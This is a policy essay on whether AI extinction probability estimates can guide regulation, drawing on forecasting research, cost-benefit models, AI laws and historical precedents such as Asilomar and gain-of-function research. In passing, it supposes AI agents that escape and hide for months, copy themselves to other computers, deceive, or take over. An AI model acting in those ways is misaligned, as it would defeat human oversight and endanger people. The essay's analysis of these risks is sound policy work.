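Most of the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed in 2024 were for several decades ahead or for 2100. The XPT forecasts that researchers have since been able to check were for at most three years ahead, while the XPT's extinction forecasts went up to 78 years ahead.

Many current estimates, including Hubinger's, cover the next ten years or less. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters had skill at ten years on both subjects. Officials can no longer dismiss these estimates merely because nobody can forecast reliably as far as 2100.

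Shortening the forecast period doesn't answer the other objections. Extinction by AI is just as unlike past events in 2036 as in 2100, and we won't learn who was right when the period ends. If humanity survives to 2036, that will favour a forecast of 0.01% over one of 10% by only 1.11 to 1 (0.9999 divided by 0.9). It would count much more strongly against a forecast of 90%, but hardly any public estimates are that high.

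AI may also change more in ten years than borders do in 25. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, not long before OpenAI announced its solution. The question had a clear answer and was only months from resolving, so forecasts about a subject that changes this quickly can be hard even when the deadline is near.

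Shorter deadlines do make it easier to test the reasoning behind an estimate. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% presumably expects some signs by 2028 or 2029, such as AI agents that escape and stay hidden for months, and could put probabilities on them now. People whose estimates were for 2100 could always answer that the signs would come later.

### Harder questions for AI forecasters

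AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, so researchers have begun to ask how quickly that skill declines on harder ones, including questions about the more distant future. Alexander (2026) describes this work in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute.

Officials usually need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a government adopts a policy. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully grasp the idea of a conditional forecast. The researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test, but they think the systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

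A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a forecast gives extinction a higher probability if governments license AI models than if they do not. Licensing might make AI more dangerous, or governments might be more likely to introduce it after something alarming has happened. To separate the two explanations, a forecaster has to hold the other circumstances fixed. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system, though nobody has yet shown that the resulting forecasts are any good.

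The institute's researchers test this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again. They can then see the full spread of outcomes, whereas in history we see only one. Tetlock and colleagues had recommended simulations for the same reason. In principle the researchers could also test forecasts over very long horizons, since centuries of game time pass in an afternoon. But Freeciv's rules are fixed, so players never meet a technology that the designers did not think of.

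It is still unclear whether AI systems can forecast AI itself, which bears on forecasts of extinction. Alexander calls the field an anomaly because forecasters who do well elsewhere have underestimated its progress every year. Some of the experts he spoke to doubt that AI poses a special problem. If it does, that weakens the case for using AI forecasters in AI policy and in deciding which safety projects to fund, where Alexander would most like to use them.

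### Wider ranges and base rates

Forecasters who know their accuracy falls with distance should be less confident in their distant estimates. Statistical models make a similar adjustment automatically. In *Does the forecast horizon matter?*, a study of sales forecasts for medicines, Franses and Legerstee note that a model's forecasts tend towards the long-run average as the horizon grows. A weather forecaster likewise uses today's pressure map to forecast tomorrow's weather, but the March average to forecast next March's.

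For a yes-or-no event, this means moving the estimate towards the base rate:

Adjusted estimate = *w* × judgment + (1 − *w*) × base rate

The weight *w* falls from 1 towards 0 as the event gets further away or the forecaster's skill becomes more doubtful. The last term is a problem for AI because nobody has agreed on a base rate. Suppose the judgment is 10% and the weight is one half. If we set the base rate at zero because no technology has ever wiped us out, the adjusted estimate is 5%. If we set it at 3.8%, which Laplace's rule gives for the 24 general-purpose technologies, the estimate is 6.9%. With a weight of one tenth, the two estimates are 1.0% and 4.4%. The less we trust the judgment, the more the result depends on which base rate we choose.

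Widening the range of a forecast can raise its average. Suppose a forecaster considers 0.1%, 0.32% and 1% equally likely to be the right figure for the risk. The average is 0.47%. If the forecaster becomes less certain and widens the values to 0.01%, 0.32% and 10%, the average rises to 3.4%, although the middle value has not changed. A sceptic who persuades worried forecasters to be less certain about 2100 may therefore raise some of their estimates, unless the sceptic also persuades them that the base rate is close to zero.

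## Which policy uses the argument would rule out

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using AI extinction probabilities in public policy, but some policy uses need much less accuracy than others. A minister who only wants to know whether experts are worried can use a very rough figure, but a regulator enforcing a legal limit on the risk needs an estimate that would stand up in court.

### Showing concern and ranking risks

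In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say people mostly use the estimates to signal that some group of experts takes the risk seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor don't much mind this use, which needs almost no precision, since 3% and 10% would signal the same thing. Their only doubt is whether the number helps, because people interpret the same figure so differently.

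Campaigners can make their case without a probability. On 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon's post, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to US Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards. They called the risks "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential". They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as evidence but gave no probability.

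To rank AI against other dangers, a government needs the gap between two risks to be larger than the likely error in either estimate. The chance that an asteroid over 1 km wide will hit the Earth in a century is about one in 6,000, or 0.017%. The XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38%, is more than 20 times that. AI would still rank above asteroids if that median were ten times too high, but not if it were a hundred times too high.

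Rankings also vary less than the estimates behind them. Growiec and Prettner report that Metaculus forecasters put the risk of extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points from AI, and that the philosopher Toby Ord put his total at about 17%, with 10 points from AI. Ord's total is more than three times as high, yet AI accounts for about 60% of both. A pessimist who inflates every risk will still rank them sensibly. That doesn't help if the bias is specific to AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect.

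### The break-even probability

Ranking dangers by size does not tell a government where to spend money, because it may have no good way to reduce the largest one. Cost-benefit analysis takes this into account. Let *p* be the probability of extinction, *L* the value of what people would lose, *r* the share of the risk that a policy removes, and *C* its cost. The policy is worth having if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the break-even probability is:

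*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, losing 8 billion lives would cost $80,000 trillion. A policy that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by a tenth, for example from 1% to 0.9%, would break even if the probability of extinction were $1 trillion / (0.1 × $80,000 trillion), or 0.0125%.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask why it would matter if policymakers believed the risk was 1% when it was really 0.01%, since both sound low. In this example, the difference determines whether the policy is worthwhile. Its expected benefit is $80 trillion at 1% but $0.8 trillion at 0.01%, which is less than it costs. The gap between the XPT medians doesn't affect the decision, because the benefit is about $30 trillion at the superforecasters' 0.38% and $240 trillion at the AI experts' 3%. An official only needs to know whether even the lower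 median is more than about 30 times too high, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is possible.

The assumed tenth is as much of a guess as the probability. The table shows the policy's expected net benefit, in trillions of dollars, for other values.

| Effect on the risk | Break-even probability | If risk is 0.01% | If 0.38% | If 1% | If 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 10% | 0.0125% | −0.2 | +29 | +79 | +239 |
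| Cuts it by 1% | 0.125% | −0.9 | +2.0 | +7 | +23 |
| Cuts it by 0.1% | 1.25% | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.2 | +1.4 |
| Raises it by 1% | None | −1.1 | −4.0 | −9 | −25 |

If the policy removes only a thousandth of the risk, the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts does determine whether the policy is worth adopting. If the policy raises the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to do, a higher probability of extinction makes it worse. The people who fear AI most therefore have the most reason to find out whether a proposed restriction might backfire.

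Most officials would not even be sure whether the policy lowers or raises the risk. Suppose an official sees a 60% chance that the policy cuts the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance that the policy raises it by a tenth. The average effect is a 2% cut, and the break-even probability rises to 0.0625%. At even odds, the average effect is zero, and no probability of extinction would justify spending anything on the policy.

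The result also depends on whose lives are counted. If the US government paid the whole trillion and counted only its own 340 million residents, it would need an extinction probability of at least 0.29% to justify the spending, which is only a little below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### An economist's estimate of how much to spend

Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, works out a fuller version in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. In his model's baseline, AI brings a one-off 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He counts only the lives of people alive today.

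In a draft from March 2025, Jones concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years on reducing extinction risk from AI. When he varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1%. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending reduced it too little.

The draft appears to inflate these figures by mistake, because its equations seem to include the cost of one year's spending but the effect of ten. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, and in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values an average American's remaining life, after discounting, at about 120 years of consumption, so removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth about 0.4 years of consumption, a quarter of the cost.

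If we count the cost of all ten years, the baseline justifies no spending at a 1% risk and 15.8% of GDP at a 10% risk, with a break-even probability of about 2.4%. Hubinger's estimate would then justify very large spending, and the 1.1% that the XPT's AI experts gave for 2050 would justify none. The break-even probability also depends on how effective the spending is, and neither Jones nor anyone else has data on that. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the break-even probability falls to about 1%.

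In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that most of his scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year. Much smaller programmes could be easier to justify, since the first few billion dollars of safety research would presumably go to the most promising work.

### Pascal's wager and unlimited stakes

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with Pascal's wager would apply even if the probabilities were reliable, because some people count everyone who might ever be born, including simulated people, among the losses from extinction. A larger loss lowers the break-even probability. If we count a hundred trillion future people at $10 million each, the break-even probability in the example falls from 0.0125% to one in a hundred million.

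No forecaster can tell a risk of one in a hundred million from a risk of one in ten billion, so evidence no longer affects the decision when risks are this small. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor are relieved that policymakers pay little attention to infinities, but they think the idea strongly influences people in AI safety.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the sceptics' 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that the impact of an AI catastrophe is so astronomical that it "dwarfs the probability in scale". Taken literally, this makes the probability irrelevant, and anyone could say the same about a different imaginary catastrophe.

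Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by leaving future generations out of their argument. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they argue that democratic governments cannot rely on the appeal to future people, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

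This is a good answer to Pascal, but it doesn't resolve the dispute about the probability. Even if we count only living people, a 1% risk of losing billions of lives could support drastic measures, including a halt to AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, which is why they insist that nobody has a sound method for arriving at 1%.

### Setting a maximum acceptable risk

A government could instead set a ceiling, as regulators do for some industrial hazards, and forbid any AI system whose extinction risk exceeds it. Growiec and Prettner ask how high the ceiling should be. They compare a world in which people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over. In the second world, AI either kills everyone at once or brings growth of 30% a year for ever. If *W*₀ is the total welfare in the first world and *W*₁ the welfare in the second if all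 goes well, the highest acceptable risk is:

*p* = 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁

The highest extinction risk a planner should accept depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists express as a coefficient of relative risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, utility rises without limit, and the planner should accept a risk of up to 45%. With 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, utility has an upper limit, so even great wealth adds little, and the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%. With 2, it is about 0.001%.

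The highest ceiling is about 40,000 times the lowest, although all three coefficients are within the range that economists have estimated. Both XPT medians are above 0.28% and far below 45%, so a government that accepted this model would get the same answer from the superforecasters as from the AI experts, but could get the opposite answer by choosing a different coefficient. Growiec and Prettner themselves call the use of such preferences for extinction "uncharted territory".

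The comparison also leaves out some options. "The AI Dilemma", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends an earlier model by Jones to include a pause for safety work and the possibility of growth without advanced AI. Both additions make a high risk harder to justify.

Growiec and Prettner say that even on Yann LeCun's low estimate, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger. This overstates what LeCun's view implies. The calculation assumes that AI has already taken over, with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of a later one, but in their own illustration of his view, a takeover has only a 0.5% chance.

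Even a government that agreed on a ceiling for extinction probability could not enforce it. A regulator would have to show that a particular system was above 0.28%, or a developer that it was below, and neither could do so with existing measurements, so the sceptical argument does rule out this use. Regulators can still set limits on things they can test, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers, but those are not limits on the probability of extinction.

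### Pauses, licences and open models

To justify a particular restriction, an official needs a probability of extinction, an estimate of how much the restriction would change it, and an explanation for the people it would burden. Narayanan and Kapoor most want to stop this use of the probabilities, and their premise about legitimacy applies to it directly. Their argument rules out a pause if the only reason for it is that someone respected put the risk of extinction at 10%.

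Kapoor and Narayanan's more recent case against restrictions, however, hardly depends on the probability of extinction. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands won't work for long. Nuclear non-proliferation had a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are a few months behind the best ones. To stop the spread, a government would have to license models, restrict open-weight ones (which anyone can download and run) and control access to the rest.

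In the break-even formula, this claim means that *r* is small. It would hold whether the risk was 0.01% or 10%, and people can check it by measuring how quickly open models catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, for example whether they would limit the movement of researchers between countries.

Kapoor and Narayanan give two precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and encryption now protects online banking. They admit that history also has counterexamples,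 such as the public accepting more government surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

They concede that export controls on chips are a modest measure that reasonable people can disagree about, that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limits on access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

The essay's weak point is that it concerns misuse. If the worry is that a company will lose control of its own most powerful system, it matters much less that others will have a similar one in six months. A rule for the handful of leading developers would cover those systems, and its *r* might be considerable. Narayanan and Kapoor would need a different argument against that rule. In 2024 they mainly argued that the estimates were unreliable and promised to explain later why restrictions increase the risk.

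### What the sceptics would do instead

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the sceptics proposed resilience and research to reduce uncertainty as the alternative to restrictions. In their 2026 essay, they call for experts to use AI to search for cybersecurity weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and for rewards for people who report flaws in more than just tech companies' products. Against biological attacks, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They also support transparency requirements, audits, and legal protection for outside safety researchers, which they describe as common ground with people who consider AI abnormal.

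Better hospital cybersecurity and DNA screening can be justified without an extinction probability. Hospitals need better defences against hackers whether or not AI ever threatens humanity, and DNA screening would also hinder terrorists who don't use AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is getting many separate bodies to cooperate, which the US government is bad at organising. They see this weakness as one reason officials are tempted to act against a few AI companies. A critic could reply that if the government cannot protect thousands of hospitals, a rule for five companies may be the better policy because officials can carry it out.

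Resilience also cannot help humanity recover from extinction, a limit that Kapoor and Narayanan do not discuss. Better defences could still stop an attack early, so the programme reduces the risk, but it leaves less room for mistakes as the possible damage grows.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that resilience policies can withstand its criticisms, and objects mainly to the view of AI behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that companies won't deploy systems they can't control, because such systems are too error-prone to make business sense. The paper replies that leading developers are racing each other and may accept errors to move faster, and that AI could help people make biological weapons without ever acting on its own.

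In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether research can reduce the uncertainty. They compare catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system's own goals lead to disaster, with the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave YR4 a roughly 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already on course either to hit or to miss, and further measurements settled which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where a 10% risk reflects decisions that nobody has made yet. They argue that AI is more like nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of future choices about how to use it.

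Both comparisons are partly right. Experiments can show whether a given training method produces deceptive systems, so that kind of uncertainty will shrink, but they can't show whether a company under pressure will skip the safety tests. A government that waits for research to settle the question may therefore get only part of the answer.

### What AI laws rest on

Most AI rules that governments have adopted do not use an extinction probability. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53, from 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

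SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Forecasters disagree much less about disasters of roughly this size than about extinction, as the LEAP medians of 62% and 70% showed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in state and foreign rules around published safety frameworks.

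Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026, but it had three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Measure | Main features | What triggers or supports them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Computing power and capabilities |
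| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Computing power and revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Audits, incident reports, risk assessments | Size of developer, evaluations |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Government approval before release | Evaluations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluations, possible limits on the pace of progress | Evaluations |

The details of the FRONTIER Act come from the July 2026 version, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. She had earlier backed a broader federal draft, the Great American AI Act, and according to LawAI, a legal research group, she cited the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model as her reason. Like the campaigners who wrote to the Senate, she could point to something that had already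 happened.

The objection in the 2024 essay therefore mostly doesn't apply to these laws and bills. Thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations are somewhat arbitrary, but a company can find out whether it has crossed one. Kapoor and Narayanan still oppose licensing, so they would presumably reject the MONITOR Act, but they would have to base their case on its costs and effects.

Extinction estimates could still influence policy indirectly. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator would have to decide which test results make a model too dangerous to release. An official who privately puts the risk of extinction at 10% will probably set a different threshold from one who puts it at 0.01%. The estimate would not appear in the law or in the official's reasons, so a company that lost its licence would have no opportunity to challenge it.

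## Whether the same standard would block policy on other new hazards

Governments have often restricted a new technology without a reliable estimate of its potential harm, as they are now doing with AI. Critics can use this history to argue that Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning "proves too much", meaning that it also leads to conclusions hardly anyone accepts. If a government may not act on a hazard that has no base rate, no trusted model and no forecasting record, then several widely admired decisions were mistakes.

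The strength of this objection depends on which part of the sceptics' position it targets. AI as Normal Technology mainly argues that officials should disregard the estimates, so they could still act for other reasons. But the essay also recommends that governments choose policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible". A pause in research can hardly pass that test, because it helps only if the research is dangerous.

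### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, combined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put the result back into live *E. coli*, but dropped the plan after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. By 1973 new methods allowed researchers to combine DNA from any two organisms, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, everyone complied.

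Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the halt. Their summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), gave no probability of harm. They wrote that nobody knew how likely the feared dangers were and that estimating them would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and they treated this ignorance as a reason for caution. Most research could resume under four levels of containment, from lab coats to air locks. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists postponed a few kinds of work, such as copying the genes for toxins.

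The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the resulting guidelines a condition of funding. As research continued without causing the feared diseases, the NIH relaxed the guidelines, and by 2015 they placed few limits on research. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the call for the halt but voted against the organisers' document at Asilomar. He later called the halt "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations. The halt delayed some promising work and led to years of political argument, but its direct harm was modest.

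Grace found that the debate relied on intuition and speculation, with no clear reference class. Most of the precautions were useful only if the danger was real, with better laboratory safety as the main exception. The sceptics' test would therefore have ruled out the halt. Someone who thinks Watson was right will accept that result, but most scientists remember Asilomar as a model of responsible conduct.

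### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases would drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Laboratory work supported the chemistry, and instruments had found CFCs throughout the lower atmosphere, but nobody had observed the predicted loss of ozone.

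In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone, with a range of 2% to 20%. Its panel thought regulation would almost certainly become necessary, but advised waiting up to two years for better measurements. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Manufacturers switched to other propellants at little cost. The academy's estimate rose to about 16% in 1979 and fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984, so waiting for a stable estimate would have delayed the ban for years.

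In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Atmospheric models had not predicted the loss because they left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet published the decisive evidence that chlorine was to blame. American officials expected the cuts to cost their country tens of billions of dollars over the following century and to bring far larger benefits.

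These decisions fit the sceptics' view better than Asilomar does. Regulators had a chemical mechanism that anyone could test, and the disputed figures were estimates of the size of the damage, not the chance of an unprecedented event. But the models were unreliable, and at first they underestimated the damage over Antarctica.

### Risky pathogen research

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two research teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work in early 2012, and it lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

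A July 2014 statement by a group of scientists (Cambridge Working Group, 2014) cited recent accidents with smallpox, anthrax and bird flu at leading American laboratories. That October, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. About 18 NIH projects may have met that definition.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause with a calculation:

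Chance of a pandemic = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads worldwide

American high-security laboratories had four recorded infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Models of how flu spreads gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. Lipsitch and Inglesby concluded that a year's work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The 2 million looks like a slip, because if 24% of seven billion people caught the virus and 1% of those died, the toll would be about 17 million. That figure also fits their lowest estimate of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

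Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same records. He pointed out that none of the four infections involved a virus, so he took the rate as below one in 70,000 for each worker per year. He then reduced the risk for the precautions in his own laboratory and for the nature of the virus:

| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|
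| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 0.1 |
| Vaccinated staff | 0.35 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 0.2 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 0.01 |
| Quarantine | 0.01 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 0.5 |

Multiplied together, these cut the risk by a factor of nearly three million. Fouchier concluded that a worker in his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years.

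Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factors of 10 and 100 arbitrary. They thought drugs and vaccines would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They also noted that a record with no infections is compatible with any infection rate up to about three divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is 0.15%, almost the same as the 0.2% they had started from. A laboratory's precautions also do not help if the virus is taken out by mistake, and in three recent accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had taken dangerous material out of secure laboratories without realising what it was.

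The NIH paid the consultants Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent, 1,001-page assessment of gain-of-function research, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarises the results. The consultants mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. They found, for example, that making bird flu contagious between people greatly increases the risk, while most other changes to it do not. They also said that nobody can translate results from ferrets into a rate of spread in human cities.

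*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) reports that Gryphon's consultants could not find any recorded infections in the relevant laboratories. To get an absolute figure, they assumed that three infections had gone unnoticed in 100 laboratories over 20 years, which implied a pandemic every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz, a critic of the research, then used the consultants' figures to estimate the danger from altered bird flu. The table converts the estimates to years of work in one laboratory.

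| Estimate | Type of work | Laboratory-years per event |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Contagious, deadly flu | 1,000 to 10,000 per pandemic |
| Gryphon Scientific | Mostly seasonal flu, three infections assumed | 75,000 to 500,000 per pandemic |
| Klotz | Altered bird flu | 5.6 million per pandemic |
| Fouchier | Altered bird flu, his laboratory only | Over 33 billion per infection passed on |

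Lipsitch and Inglesby's risk estimate differs from Fouchier's by a factor of at least three million, although both started from the same records. Even the lower estimates did not settle the policy. Klotz multiplied his small probability by 90 million deaths, got 16 expected deaths per laboratory per year, and called for a ban.

The government had paused the funding partly to get a proper risk assessment, but the assessment did not produce a reliable probability. A working group of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, acknowledged this in a 2016 draft of the board's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research*. The group warned that the comparisons also depended on which natural virus was chosen, since almost nothing looks dangerous beside the 1918 flu. It still recommended extra review for experiments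 likely to create a virus both highly contagious and highly virulent, and said some studies should not go ahead. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and adopted a review of this kind.

### Nuclear weapons and mirror bacteria

After Hiroshima, it was clear what a nuclear weapon could do, but nobody could calculate the chance of a nuclear war. The nuclear policy scholar James Acton has compared forecasting nuclear use to predicting a modern American presidential election from only the four held before 1804.

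Governments acted against the nuclear threat without knowing how likely an attack was. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion on its nuclear arsenal between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars, largely to deter one. A 1946 law gave the US government sole ownership of the material for nuclear bombs and made information about the bombs secret from the moment anyone produced it. Private companies could not own the material until 1964. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

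Mirror bacteria are the closest of these hazards to superintelligence, because nobody has built either. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things use only one form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating a bacterium made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so such an organism might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Experiments show that mirror-image proteins resist digestion and provoke weak immune responses, but the idea that a whole mirror cell could thrive in nature is an inference.

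The scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, thought creating one was at least a decade away and gave no probability of disaster. They asked funders not to support the work without compelling evidence that it would be safe, but exempted mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines. This restraint sacrifices little, because hardly anyone has yet invested in building the organism. The policy would still fail the sceptics' test, because it has no benefit if mirror bacteria are harmless.

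### Three ways to tell the cases apart

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that those hazards had a demonstrated mechanism, that the restrictions were narrow or temporary, or that the decisions did not depend on an estimate, but none of these answers covers all the cases.

| Case | Demonstrated mechanism | Narrow or temporary | No reliance on an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No | Yes | Yes |
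| CFCs in spray cans, 1978 | Partly | Yes | No |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Mostly | No | No |
| Pathogen funding pause, 2014 | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Partly | Narrow but open-ended | Yes |

Recombinant DNA is the hardest case for the first answer, because scientists stopped before anyone had made a dangerous organism. The sceptics can reply that the scientists stopped voluntarily and that the later rules were conditions of public funding. NSABB similarly holds that scientists are entitled to freedom from unnecessary interference but not to funding. On that view, neither Asilomar nor the 2014 pause limited anyone's freedom the way a ban on open AI models would.

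Nuclear weapons policy and the Montreal Protocol are counterexamples to the second answer, since governments imposed large costs with no end date. But the physical evidence was strong in both cases, and the restrictions based on weaker evidence were cheap, brief or voluntary. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed roughly this sliding scale in May 2026, with more costly restrictions requiring stronger evidence. It makes modest rules for AI easier to defend than a long halt to its development.

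The third answer defends the sceptics' narrow claim well, because NIH officials could act on accidents and plausible arguments while Lipsitch and Fouchier disagreed about the probability. But sceptics who give this answer have to drop their demand that every policy be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. Without that demand, the unreliability of p(doom) is no reason for inaction.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They wrote in 2024 that if they believed the Metaculus forecast of human-machine parity by 2040 in a meaningful sense, they would support making a safe transition a global priority. That would be a large commitment based on a forecast of what AI can do, without any estimate of the probability of extinction.

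### Why an alien invasion does not qualify

A government that acts without probability estimates needs another way to rule out idle fears. Otherwise it would also have to prepare for an alien invasion, the example sceptics use. Expert concern alone is not enough, since Stephen Hawking warned in 2010 that contact with aliens might go as badly for humanity as Columbus's arrival went for Native Americans.

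Price recommends listening to experts on new risks "insofar as you can tell who they are", and warns that people with interests at stake will often attack the messengers. The advice is useful, but in the pathogen dispute the people who knew the laboratories best also depended on the research. Fouchier disclosed his funding and a patent in his letter. The same problem applies to AI researchers, whose employers profit from the technology, and to safety researchers, whose careers depend on it being dangerous.

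Incidents are better evidence, because they show that part of the feared sequence can happen. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. They include a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. Few people died, but the outbreaks show that such viruses can escape. There is no comparable evidence for the alien invasion, and in 2023 a NASA-appointed panel found no evidence that unexplained sightings in the sky had an extraterrestrial origin.

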